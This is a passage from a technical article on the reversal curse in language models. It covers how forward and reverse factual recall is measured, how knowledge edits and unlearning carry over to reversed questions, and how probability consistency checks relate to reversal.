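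The other encoding question includes the same text but ends with a question about the bassist. The forward and reverse questions each have two wordings. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions, and the team discarded a fact if a web search found more than one possible answer to any of its questions.

Each model answers every question eight times. A question's grade *g* is the number of correct answers divided by the number of correct and incorrect ones, leaving out vague answers and refusals. Calderon and colleagues then define two terms:

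$$\text{encodes a fact: } g>0.5 \text{ on at least one encoding question},$$
$$\text{knows a fact: } g>0.5 \text{ on all four forward and reverse questions}.$$

They made the second definition stricter on purpose. One success in a helpful context is enough to show that the model has stored something, whereas knowledge should survive a change of wording or direction. They always test encoding with thinking turned off, so that the model can't work out the answer from other facts. (Thinking here means writing out intermediate text before answering.)

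They tested 13 models, including these:

| Model | Encodes | Knows without thinking | Knows with or without thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.4% | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.5% | 66.6% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.8% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.6% | 66.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4% | 36.8% | 45.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3% | 1.0% | 1.9% |

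The strongest models encode 95–98% of the facts but know far fewer of them without thinking. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% from the most visited fifth. Of the facts it encoded, it knew only 63.3% of those from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited.

Every model except Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones. GPT-5 answered forward questions correctly for 82.9% of the facts it encodes and reverse questions for 74%, counting a fact only if the model passed both wordings of the question. Rewording a question without changing its direction made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

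GPT-5 knew about 65% of its encoded facts in both directions. Combining this with the scores for each direction gives an approximate breakdown:

| | Reverse right | Reverse wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Forward right | 65% | 18% |
| Forward wrong | 9% | 8% |

GPT-5 answered both the forward and reverse questions correctly for 65% of the facts, not much more than the 61% expected if success in the two directions were unrelated. It answered the reverse question correctly for 78% of the facts it got right in the forward direction, and for 55% of the rest. One would expect a stronger relationship, if only because some facts are better known than others.

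The nine-point gap between directions doesn't measure the strength of the reversal curse, because WikiProfile records the order of a fact in one paragraph, and other training text may state the same fact in reverse. For example, an article about Friends Again may well end with the bands its members formed later. Seeing facts in both orders probably explains much of why GPT-5 scores 74% while models fine-tuned on facts in a single order score near zero.

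Some reverse questions also contain extra clues. Many films have premiered at the Rome Film Festival, so the reverse question about *There's Still Tomorrow* names its director, and that name may be enough to identify the film. Calderon and colleagues found that the gap remains when they compare answers of the same type, such as people or places, but they did not match the two names for fame.

Calderon and Yona's August 2026 summary of the work reported the same 13 models, which are no longer new. There seem to be no published WikiProfile results for later models, so it is unclear whether the gap has since narrowed.

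### Whether the missing answers are stored

Calderon and colleagues conclude that the reversal curse is a failure of recall and that models do associate the two entities in both directions. Their evidence is that reverse multiple-choice questions were easier than forward ones for nine of the 13 models and about equally hard for the other four. They argue that a model without the reverse association should struggle with reverse questions in either format.

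GPT-5 can pick Bobby Paterson's band from four options without being able to recall the band from his name, because the options include the band's name. It can start from "Love and Money" and use its forward knowledge to get to Paterson, whose name is in the question.

The high encoding scores don't show whether models know facts in both directions either. Both encoding questions give the text before the target and ask for the target, so they test only the forward direction. If models store the two directions as separate entries, as Coda-Forno and colleagues tentatively concluded, a model could encode a fact by this definition and have no reverse entry. A matching reverse test would be hard to build from the same paragraph, because the text usually contains the source, often as the page title.

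*Delving into the Reversal Curse* provides better evidence about multiple choice, because the researchers controlled the order of the facts. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities, leaving out the group that appeared in both orders. They then asked open questions and questions with four options. These are the ranges across the six models, where guessing would score 25% on multiple choice:

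| Order in training | Question | Open | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Forward: description from name | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | Reverse: name from description | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | Forward: name from description | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | Reverse: description from name | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

(The open scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appear in the response.)

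After name-first training, the models did about as well on reverse multiple-choice questions as on forward ones, even though they could answer almost none of the reverse questions without answer options. The WikiProfile results show the same pattern. After description-first training, however, the models could produce the correct name without options about nine times in ten but did no better than guessing when choosing it from a list, so recognition is not simply an easier test of the same knowledge.

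Lin and colleagues explain that models start from names when they look for a fact, so they can recall a description only if the name came before it in training. The researchers asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact before choosing an option. In every set of questions, at least 70% of the facts began with a name, and usually more than 90% did. One model, asked to match a composer's description with a name, wrote that one of the wrong options was the composer and then chose him.

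Two attempts to remove this bias failed. Training for 20 passes through the data instead of three left the multiple-choice scores near chance. Training on multiple-choice questions about other invented people improved scores only on questions about those people.

Lin and colleagues take the success after name-first training as a sign that models understand that the name and the description refer to the same person. But their own explanation needs only a forward link from name to description. They do rule out the simpler possibility that the models just remember which names and descriptions occurred together, since that would have helped equally whichever came first.

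By contrast, the Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned failed the reverse multiple-choice test. The scoring may explain the difference. If researchers only compare the probabilities of the options, without listing them in the prompt, the model can't start from the names. Gemini's errors are consistent with this kind of scoring.

These fine-tuned models are all much weaker than GPT-5, which may handle multiple-choice questions differently. One could check this by sorting the WikiProfile facts by whether GPT-5 can answer the forward question. If GPT-5 relies on forward knowledge to recognize reverse answers, it should do much worse on facts whose forward question it can't answer. One could also sample many answers to the open reverse question and see whether the correct name appears more often than similar names. This could reveal a weak reverse association without showing the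 model the answer.

### One model with three scores

The scores can differ greatly. Suppose the training text names the bassists of 100 bands, with the band first, and a model has learned 80 of these facts. Ten of the 80 also appeared with the bassist first, and the model has learned those in both directions.

| Question | How the model answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | It recalls the bassist for 80 bands | 80% |
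| Reverse | It recalls the band for 10 bassists | 10% |
| Reverse, with four bands listed | It looks up each band and finds the bassist in 80 cases, then guesses on the other 20 | 85% |

Depending on the question, the same model seems to know most of the facts or hardly any.

The model can score even higher on the third test by elimination. If it hasn't learned who played bass in Love and Money, it can rule out any other band whose bassist it has learned. With an 80% chance of having learned each one, it can rule out all three other bands 51% of the time, two of them 38% of the time and one 10% of the time. By guessing among the remaining options, it gets 74% of the 20 unlearned facts right on average, and its total score rises to 95%.

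Elimination is much less useful on forward questions, because the options are four bassists and the model can recall a bassist's band in only a tenth of cases. It would score about 86% on these questions. A model with almost no reverse knowledge can therefore score higher on reverse multiple-choice questions than on forward ones, as nine of the models did on WikiProfile.

The answer options can add to this effect. In the WikiProfile question about the band that Paterson formed with former members of Friends Again, one of the wrong options is Friends Again, which the question's wording rules out. Requiring correct answers in most of eight attempts at each wording removes nearly all lucky guesses, but a model can still eliminate wrong options.

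### What thinking changes

Thinking helps most where unaided recall is weakest. For GPT-5, it added 12 points on forward questions and 19 on reverse ones, reducing the gap from nine points to two. Models trained to think recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall without thinking, compared with at most about 20% of the facts they did not encode.

Thinking also made these models more consistent across the eight attempts, so they weren't just producing a wider variety of guesses. The Gemma 3 models had no such training and only received a prompt to reason step by step. With this prompt, their answers generally became less consistent, and the gap between directions did not narrow.

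Calderon and colleagues see the recovered answers as further evidence that models had stored them. This is convincing for forward questions, but on reverse questions thinking could help in the same way as the listed options do. The model could write down some Scottish bands of the 1980s, recall who played in each, and stop when it gets to Bobby Paterson. It would then have found the answer without having stored any link from Paterson to the band.

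Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, examined what models write when they think about simple factual questions. The models tended to list candidate answers, recall related facts or describe how they would search, and rarely derived an answer step by step. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but with thinking it listed the kings in order and got the right answer. It also answered correctly with thinking turned off when the researchers gave it the list with the tenth king left out.

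But the content of the thinking is only part of the explanation. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini's thinking with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and it still helped:

| Test | No thinking | Meaningless text | Real thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA-Verified | 20.6% | 26.2% | 27.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 45.7% | 55.4% | 56.9% |

They suggest that the model uses the extra tokens for further computation. The scores are for single answers, and real thinking had a clearer advantage when the model had many attempts at each question.

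They did not report forward and reverse questions separately, but the meaningless text would be a good test of the two explanations because it contains no candidate bands for the model to check. If it narrowed the gap between directions as much as real thinking does, listing candidates probably would not explain the improvement.

Thinking can also lead to wrong answers when it contains false claims. On EntityQuestions, Gekhman and colleagues found that 71.1% of final answers were correct when all the factual claims in the thinking were true, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this difference arises because hard questions produce more errors in both the thinking and the answer, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared answers to the same question.

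In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) tested four reasoning models on trivia and search questions, with and without an added instruction to think step by step. They conclude that, by default, the models don't reason as well as they could when recalling facts, though further training can improve this. A model may therefore have a fact stored even if it fails to recall it with thinking turned on.

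### What to report, and when a model doesn't know

Researchers should choose test facts independently of the model being tested, and report the forward and reverse results for each fact as well as the averages. If a model scores 80% forward and 70% in reverse, it may have answered anywhere from 50% to 70% of the facts correctly in both directions. For models with public training text, researchers can also count how often each name appears and check which one comes first. Without this information, they can report a difference between directions but can't attribute it to the order of the names in the training text.

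An evaluation should score recall and recognition separately and state whether the prompt included the options. Reporting the number of attempts and the passing rule is just as important. GPT-4's 33% required one success in ten attempts, whereas GPT-5's 74% required success in a majority of attempts with each of two wordings, so the two figures don't measure progress between the models. An evaluation should also report results with and without thinking, and distinguish refusals from wrong answers.

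A failed reverse question alone doesn't justify saying that the model does not know the fact. What one can conclude depends on the other results for the same fact:

| Result | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Forward right, reverse wrong | The model has learned the fact but did not produce the source from the target |
| Forward and reverse wrong, but the model completes the original passage | It has probably stored the fact but needs more context to retrieve it |
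| Open reverse question wrong, multiple choice right | It may have used forward knowledge or elimination, so a reverse association remains unproven |
| Wrong without thinking, right with it | It can reach the answer with more computation, by recall or by inference |
| Wrong on every kind of question, in several wordings and with thinking | It probably does not know the fact |

Even the last conclusion is provisional, because Gekhman and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had encoded a fact but failed to produce it after a very large number of attempts. A practical standard would be to say "the model does not know this" only after it has failed in both directions, in the original context and with thinking, and otherwise to state which question it failed.

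How many of these tests are necessary depends on the purpose. For someone who wants to use a model to identify people from descriptions, the open reverse score is enough, because it doesn't matter whether a failure comes from storage or recall. Finding out whether a model has learned a piece of private information takes the full set, because a model that fails the reverse question may still reveal the information when asked in the forward direction.

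## Edited and deleted facts, asked from the other end

Developers sometimes want to change a single fact in a trained model, for example because it is wrong or out of date. Knowledge editing does this by adjusting a small part of the weights instead of retraining the model. Researchers usually test an edit by asking about the fact in the original wording and in paraphrases, then checking that unrelated answers stay the same. Most test edits are false statements, such as "Paris is the capital of England", so the new answer is easy to tell from the one the model learned in training.

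Paris is the source here and England the target, so the reverse question asks for the capital of England.

### Why an edit works in one direction

ROME is an influential editing method that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) describe in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. It treats a feed-forward layer as a store of keys and values and adds one new pair. The key *k*\* is what the layer receives at the last token of "Paris". The method then searches for a value *v*\* that makes the model continue "Paris is the capital of" with "England". If *W* is the layer's output matrix and *C* describes how keys vary in ordinary text, the edited matrix is

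$$W' = W + (v^*-Wk^*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

For an input with a different key *k*, the layer's output changes by

$$\alpha(k)\,(v^*-Wk^*),\qquad \alpha(k)=\frac{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k}{(C^{-1}k^*)^\top k^*}.$$

The factor α is 1 for the edited key. A paraphrase still contains "Paris", so its key is similar and most of the change takes effect. "What is the capital of England?" does not contain "Paris", so α is close to zero and the model answers as before. Even a large α would not help, because *v*\* pushes the model toward "England" and the correct answer after the edit is "Paris".

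Meng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. In their example, the model stores "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" separately from the same statement with Seattle first, and changing both takes two edits.

### Measuring edits in reverse

Ma, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Untying the Reversal Curse via Bidirectional Language Model Editing*, built a benchmark called BAKE to measure the problem. Its main part has 4,694 edits for relations whose reverse question has a single answer. They kept an edit only if the model preferred London to Paris as the capital of England beforehand. The edit passes the reverse test if the model then prefers Paris. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

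| Method | Forward | Paraphrase | Reverse | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 97.72% | 91.37% | 0.21% | 8.18% |
| MEND (a second network computes the update) | 91.10% | 70.27% | 0.48% | 9.81% |
| MEMIT (like ROME, over several layers) | 99.85% | 96.92% | 0.14% | 30.10% |
| ROME | 99.70% | 94.74% | 0.26% | 40.78% |
| BIRD | 99.90% | 96.20% | 0.28% | 42.72% |

After editing with ROME, the model passed the open reverse test for about one edit in 400, although it only had to favor one of two given answers. No method raised the average log probability of the new answer on the reverse questions.

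A method that modifies individual neurons did better, scoring 41.08% on reverse questions with the older model GPT-J. But it scored only 38.99% on forward questions, so it had not stored the new facts reliably in either direction. On Llama 2, it made both the old and the new reverse answers less probable and narrowed the gap between them, so a test that compares the two answers can count this kind of damage as an improvement.

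BIRD, in the last row, is Ma, Gu and colleagues' remedy. It assumes that, in a model's internal vectors, subject plus relation roughly equals object. While choosing *v*\*, it pulls the vector for Paris toward fitting this equation in both directions and away from the old fact. Their report of "highly promising performance in the reverse direction" holds only for the yes-or-no questions. On open reverse questions, BIRD did worse than ROME on two of four models and barely better on the other two, probably because it still stores the edit under the key for Paris.

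The yes-or-no question, whether the capital of England is Paris, contains the edited name, so the model can use the forward edit to answer it. Part of the 40.78% may also come from a tendency to answer yes. BAKE lists a score of zero for the models before editing, but Guo and colleagues point out that the filter checked only the open questions. When they gave the yes-or-no questions to two unedited diffusion models, the models agreed with the false statements 30.6% and 18.2% of the time.

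### Consequences of an edit

An edit should also change the facts that follow from it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, test this with about 5,000 edits. One of them gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe:

| What the test covers | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe's sibling is Prince |
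| Facts about the new target | The professions of Prince's siblings now include Carminowe's |
| Other routes to the source | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records now include Carminowe |
| Other names for the source | Prince Roger Nelson has the same new sibling |
| Other correct answers | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
| Other relations | Prince's mother is unchanged |

Only the first example requires a reversal. The next two combine the edit with another fact but still go from Prince to Carminowe. Cohen and colleagues applied three editing methods to five models, and the edited models did poorly on most of the six tests. Larger models did better, while edits to frequently mentioned entities caused more logical errors. The best results came from leaving the weights unchanged and putting the new fact in the prompt, where models can usually reverse it.

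Published scores for GPT-J suggest that reversal is harder than following a chain of facts. After ROME edits, the model answered 46.49% of questions that combined the new fact with another fact about the target, and 18.1% of questions from a separate multi-hop test. It passed 2.80% of BAKE's open reverse questions. The comparison is rough because the tests use different data and scoring. *ChainEdit* (2025), which uses logical rules to spread an edit to related facts, still calls logical generalization the hardest category.

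One later study did find models in which edits carry over. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, trained models with 206 million weights on 1,000 invented families. For half the families, they left out all statements about who someone's father or mother was. The models had to infer the missing parents from facts such as "B's son is C" and from the complete families. Models trained with little weight decay failed. With stronger weight decay, some models answered almost perfectly and others failed, depending on the random seed.

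In a successful model, Kim and colleagues could describe each relation by a matrix *M*. The score for subject *s* and object *o* is

$$s^\top M o = o^\top M^\top s,$$

so the transposed matrix gives the inverse relation. This description identified the correct relative more than 95% of the time in the middle layers, compared with a third by chance. Edits to such a model also changed the reverse fact and other related facts. In a model without this structure, edits succeeded only on the fact itself.

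This shows that a left-to-right model can store facts in a form that makes edits consistent, but the setting is favorable. Everyone in a family has the same middle and last name, so the question already contains most of the answer, whereas "Tom Cruise" and "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" have no names in common.

### Available and reachable answers in diffusion models

Guo and colleagues show that a forward edit to a masked diffusion model doesn't change the reverse answer, even though the model can fill in "[blank] is the capital of England" directly. They distinguish between reverse answers that are available, meaning the model's design allows it to predict the source from the target, and those that are reachable, meaning the edit takes effect when someone asks the reverse question.

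When LLaDA was given only a forward edit, α averaged 0.61 on paraphrases but only 0.08 on open reverse questions. Storing a second key, taken from the target's name, raised the average on reverse questions to 0.56.

Their method, Multi-View Edit, derives both keys from one sentence by masking it in different ways:

| Masked copy | Answer to store |
|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of [blank] | England |
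| Paris is [blank] capital [blank] [blank] | England |
| According to records, Paris is the capital of [blank] | England |
| [blank] is the capital of England | Paris |
| [blank] [blank] the [blank] of England | Paris |

For each direction, the method finds one value that makes the right answer likely across all the copies and stores it under the average of their keys. Since the key also depends on how the relation is worded, hiding some of those words helps the edit respond to other wordings. On BAKE, the scores were:

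| Edit | LLaDA, paraphrase | LLaDA, reverse | Dream, paraphrase | Dream, reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.4% | | 20.3% |
| Forward only, relation visible | 73.0% | 22.5% | 88.4% | 20.1% |
| Both directions, relation visible | 65.5% | 42.0% | 87.5% | 73.0% |
| Both directions, relation partly hidden | 84.6% | 63.2% | 96.3% | 83.6% |

The forward edit did not change the reverse scores. In LLaDA, hiding parts of the relation raised the score about as much as storing the second direction did. The number of copies does not explain this gain, since LLaDA still reached 63.8% when Guo and colleagues used the same number of copies as in the version with the relation visible.

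Like ROME, the method needs one stored entry per direction. Its advantage is that nobody has to write the reversed sentence. Published scores for left-to-right editors are much lower, but those editors stored only the forward direction, so the comparison doesn't show how well they would do with one edit per direction.

The scores also overstate what a user would see, because they again compare two answers. Guo and colleagues tested free answers on 2,272 forward questions that each model had got completely wrong. After editing, LLaDA answered 12.6% of the paraphrased questions fully correctly and Dream 20.2%. Adding copies with part of the answer already filled in raised LLaDA's score to 26.7%. Guo and colleagues did not test free answers to reverse questions.

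### Removing a fact

Unlearning is meant to remove a fact from a model, usually for privacy or safety. If the deletion works in only one direction, a question from the other end can still retrieve the old fact. This differs from a one-way edit, which leaves the new fact hard to retrieve from the other end.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, tested this with SUITE, a set of questions covering 25 facts on each of four real topics. For one topic, the 1986 Challenger disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the Challenger broke apart, and the reverse question asks which space shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff. Indirect questions replace the name with a description such as "the disaster of January 1986". Each question has 15 versions, and a fact counts as forgotten only if no version gets the model to reveal it.

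They first trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model to forget the Challenger facts using direct questions alone. They then repeated this with SUITE's training data, which add reverse questions and a wider range of facts to keep. The table shows the share of facts the model still revealed:

| Method | Direct only: direct | Direct only: reverse | SUITE data: direct | SUITE data: reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
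| None | 92% | 100% | 92% | 100% |
| NPO | 16% | 92% | 8% | 0% |
| PDU | 12% | 92% | 12% | 24% |
| RMU | 4% | 100% | 8% | 96% |
| GradDiff | 0% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| JensUn++ | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

After NPO training on direct questions, the model revealed four of the 25 facts when asked directly and 23 when asked in reverse. The NPO objective lowers the probability of "73" after a question about the Challenger, but nothing in it lowers the probability of "Challenger" after a question about the 73 seconds.

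RMU disrupts the model's internal activations. Peleg and colleagues found that every capitalized "Challenger" triggered this disruption, even in unrelated questions, but the lower-case word did not. This probably explains why RMU fails on reverse questions, which can't contain the name they ask for. GradDiff did well on reverse questions even without reverse training, but it cut accuracy from 51.1% to 23.8% on the facts the model should have kept.

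The reverse results need some caution because a model that knows only that the Challenger broke apart soon after liftoff can still answer the question about the 73 seconds. One could check this by changing the number to 20. If the model still names the Challenger, its correct answer to the original question doesn't show that it remembers the time.

Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, found the same weakness with facts from Wikidata. They trained models to forget using direct questions only, then measured how much of the correct answer still appeared in the output:

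| Model and method | Direct, before | Direct, after | Reverse, before | Reverse, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, NPO | 93% | 37% | 90% | 79% |
| Llama 3, NEDS | 93% | 0% | 90% | 28% |
| Mistral, gradient ascent | 75% | 2% | 64% | 68% |
| Mistral, NPO | 75% | 1% | 64% | 27% |
| Mistral, NEDS | 75% | 0% | 64% | 44% |

NEDS, the paper's own method, also trains the model to keep neighboring facts. It removed all the direct answers and nearly all of Mistral's answers to questions that reach the fact through several steps. But more than a quarter of the reverse answers remained in Llama, and more than two fifths in Mistral. Gradient ascent, which only trains against the correct answer, cut Mistral's direct score to almost zero but slightly raised its reverse score.

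### What an audit needs before it can say "removed"

An auditor should ask the model the same questions before and after unlearning. Otherwise, the auditor might credit the method with removing answers the model never had. For invented facts, a copy of the model that never learned them gives a better comparison, although invented facts are less entangled with the rest of a model's knowledge than real facts are.

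The questions should cover both directions and related facts, in wordings that the unlearning method did not train on. They should include yes-or-no or multiple-choice versions, since a model may recognize an answer it no longer produces. The audit should count a fact as leaked if any question reveals it, rather than average over questions. After GradDiff removed SUITE's four topics one after another, direct and indirect questions revealed 13% of the facts and reverse questions 29%, but 38% leaked through at least one question.

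A low score can also mean that the method has damaged the model, so the audit needs questions about closely related facts that should remain, and someone has to read the answers to check for gibberish. In the four-topic test with Llama, the model's answers revealed only 3% of the facts after JensUn++, Peleg and colleagues' own method, and none were gibberish. After GradDiff, 84.1% were gibberish. But JensUn++ trains the model to refuse, and a refusal doesn't show that the weights no longer contain the fact.

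*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that small changes near a model's output can ruin its test scores while leaving its internal features intact. An auditor should therefore try to bring the fact back by briefly training the model on other text, then repeat the questions in both directions. If the fact returns without appearing in that text, the method had only suppressed it. If it doesn't return, the auditor can reasonably call it removed, provided they list the questions and recovery attempts behind that claim. An auditor who has asked only forward questions can say only that the model no longer gives the answer in that direction.

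## Consistency checks that reverse the question

Testers know which answers to look for when a fact has been edited or deleted, but nobody may know the right answer when a model forecasts an election or judges a chess position. Testers can then only compare the model's answers with one another. A consistency check asks questions whose true answers must stand in a known relation, and the model passes if its own answers do too. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%, and so must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If the model doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, although the check can't show which.

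*A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) proposes another such check, which reverses a question to catch invented statements. For example, a tester asks a model for Tom Cruise's mother, then asks for the son of the woman it named. If the model gives the original name, the method counts the statement as stored knowledge, and otherwise as a hallucination. By that rule, GPT-4's correct answer that Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer would count as a hallucination, because the model fails to name Cruise when asked for her son.

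### Paraphrases, negations and forecasts

*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) tested whether models give the same answer to two wordings of a fill-in-the-blank question, such as "Homeland premiered on [blank]" and "Homeland originally aired on [blank]". BERT-Large did so for 61.1% of pairs. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23.1% accurate. Elazar and colleagues chose not to reverse the questions, because a television network has aired many shows and a model could name a different show for each wording and be right both times.

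Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about future events and counted strong violations of four rules:

| Check | Rule | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | Rewording leaves the forecast unchanged | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | A sports record, for example, never gets worse over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

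The Bayes' rule check is the closest to a reversed question because it links two events in both directions. GPT-4's 58.8% on this check is not directly comparable with its other scores, because for Bayes' rule the researchers took the square root of the discrepancy before applying the 0.2 threshold for a strong violation. A discrepancy of just over 0.04 was therefore enough. But GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this check, by five of the 51 sets of questions.

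Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* and measured violations by the profit someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. A model failed a check if its answers were at least as inconsistent as giving an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. On questions from prediction markets, OpenAI's o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 41% of the checks on conditional probabilities.

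Forecasters with more violations on the conditional check also made worse forecasts, with a correlation of 0.92 on market questions and 0.71 on news questions. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. Better models may do better at both forecasting and consistency. A forecaster can also pass the negation and paraphrase checks by always answering 50%. In *JevBench* (Feng, 2026), a dummy model that ignored its input and gave every option the same probability scored 89.4 for consistency, while the best of 21 real models scored 83.9.

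Some recent models are much more consistent, at least when the evidence is in the prompt. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) asked seven models for the probability of a claim, both directly and in parts. In one task, the parts were the probability that a news source is careful, the probability of the claim if the source is careful, and the probability of the claim if it is careless. Combining the parts should give the direct answer. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, the combined and direct answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were much less consistent. Within every model, larger discrepancies tended to occur with larger errors.

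Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs without reasoning, but do far better with reasoning and code. For forecasts, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports that most models already handle mutually exclusive and nested events correctly, but *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) calls inconsistency "the rule rather than the exception" when a model sees one event at a time. A model might give a candidate a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%, but only a 40% chance of winning by at least 1%.

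None of these tests measures whether a model can recall a stored fact in the reverse direction, so a model could pass them all and still be unable to name Pfeiffer's son.

### What the forward answers imply

Bayes' rule shows what a model's forward answers imply for the reverse question. Let *c* be a child and *p* a parent. The probability of drawing this pair from a list of parents and children is P(*c*) × P(*p* | *c*), and it is also P(*p*) × P(*c* | *p*). Setting the two equal and dividing by P(*p*) gives

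$$P(c\mid p)=\frac{P(p\mid c)\,P(c)}{\sum_{c'}P(p\mid c')\,P(c')}.$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all the children who might have this parent. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, all equally likely. After the right child's name, a model gives the parent's name a probability of 0.9, and after each of the other 9,999 names it gives it one in a million. The equal P(*c*) terms cancel, so the reverse answer should have a probability of

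$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+9{,}999\times0.000001}\approx0.99.$$

The reversed probability is higher than the forward probability of 0.9. The model gave the other 0.1 to wrong parents, which hardly affects the reversed probability because we already know who the parent is. The reversed probability depends mainly on how much probability the model gives this parent after the wrong children.

The result is sensitive to small changes in those probabilities because there are so many wrong children. If the model gave the parent's name a probability of one in 10,000 for each wrong child, the right child's reverse probability would fall to 0.47. It would fall just as far if there were a million children instead of 10,000, or if the right child were a hundredth as likely to come up as each of the others. If the parent had two children, each with a forward probability of 0.9, neither could have a reverse probability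 above about 0.5.

### Consistent about strings, inconsistent about facts

A left-to-right model's next-token predictions multiply to a single coherent distribution over all texts of a given length, and every such distribution obeys Bayes' rule. The model can therefore give the correct child a tiny probability when the question is reversed without violating the laws of probability.

In the example, the calculation gives the model's probability for the right child in the gap of "[blank]'s parent is Ruth", assuming the model is equally likely to start the sentence with any of the children. This probability is 0.99 whether or not the model was trained on reversed facts. "Ruth's child is [blank]" is part of a different string, and no law of probability connects the two, so a model can give the right name a probability of 0.99 in the first sentence and one in 30,000 in the second. These probabilities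 conflict only if we also assume that the two sentences mean the same thing.

Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. Ordinary training does not directly enforce the constraints that paraphrase and negation impose across several texts. They also point out that a token's probability is not the probability that the resulting statement is true. For example, "A computer is not an airplane" is true, but a small model gave "airplane" a probability of 0.0055 after "A computer is not an" because many other words fit there.

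Even a perfect predictor of human writing might give the right name a probability much lower than 0.99 after "Ruth's child is", because the sentence could instead say that the child is ill or six years old. Comparing the candidate names' probabilities with one another is a fairer test than comparing one name's probability with 0.99.

Asking the model to state a probability gives a different kind of evidence. Suppose it gives one team a 60% chance of winning a match and the other a 50% chance, with no draw possible. Someone could then sell it a bet on each team for $1.10 in total and pay out exactly $1. Philosophers call this a Dutch book, and Filbry and colleagues use it to test models. It works against the model's stated probabilities for the match, but would not work against its next-token probabilities if the bets were about which token comes next.

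The way researchers get a probability from a model can change the result of a check considerably. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-27B on statements and their negations, whose probabilities should add up to 1. The sums were off by 0.293 on average when the researchers used the probabilities of the model's first token, and by 0.122 when the model wrote out a number.

### Choosing the child by asking about the parent

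If both sentences did draw on one distribution over parents and children, a tester could use either of them to find a parent's child. Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

$$\ln P(p\mid c)=\ln P(c\mid p)-\ln P(c)+\ln P(p).$$

The last term is the same for every candidate child. So if we score each child by how strongly the parent predicts it, minus the probability of the child's name on its own, the ranking should match the one we get from how strongly each child predicts the parent.

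Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, compared the two rankings using real families from Wikidata and four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For each parent, they scored a list of possible children in two ways. The forward score was the probability of the parent's name after "[child]'s parent is". The reverse score was the probability of the child's name after "[parent]'s child is", and the correction subtracted its log probability after "The child is". These are the percentages of parents for whom the top-ranked candidate was really their child:

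| Method | 1,390 selected parents | 512 other parents, random wrong names | The same 512, similar wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 90.7 | 87.9 | 71.3 |
| Reverse, tuned correction | 80.6 | 74.6 | 57.2 |
| Reverse, full correction | 75.2 | 73.4 | 55.9 |
| Reverse, no correction | 71.8 | 60.2 | 46.9 |
| Matching surnames, no model | 72.7 | 56.1 | 45.1 |

Seo and Lim's test on the selected parents favored the forward method. They included a family only if one of the models ranked the right parent above fifteen wrong ones, and they also used forward scores to choose the candidates. For the other 512 parents, they built the candidate lists without using any scores, and the forward method still did better.

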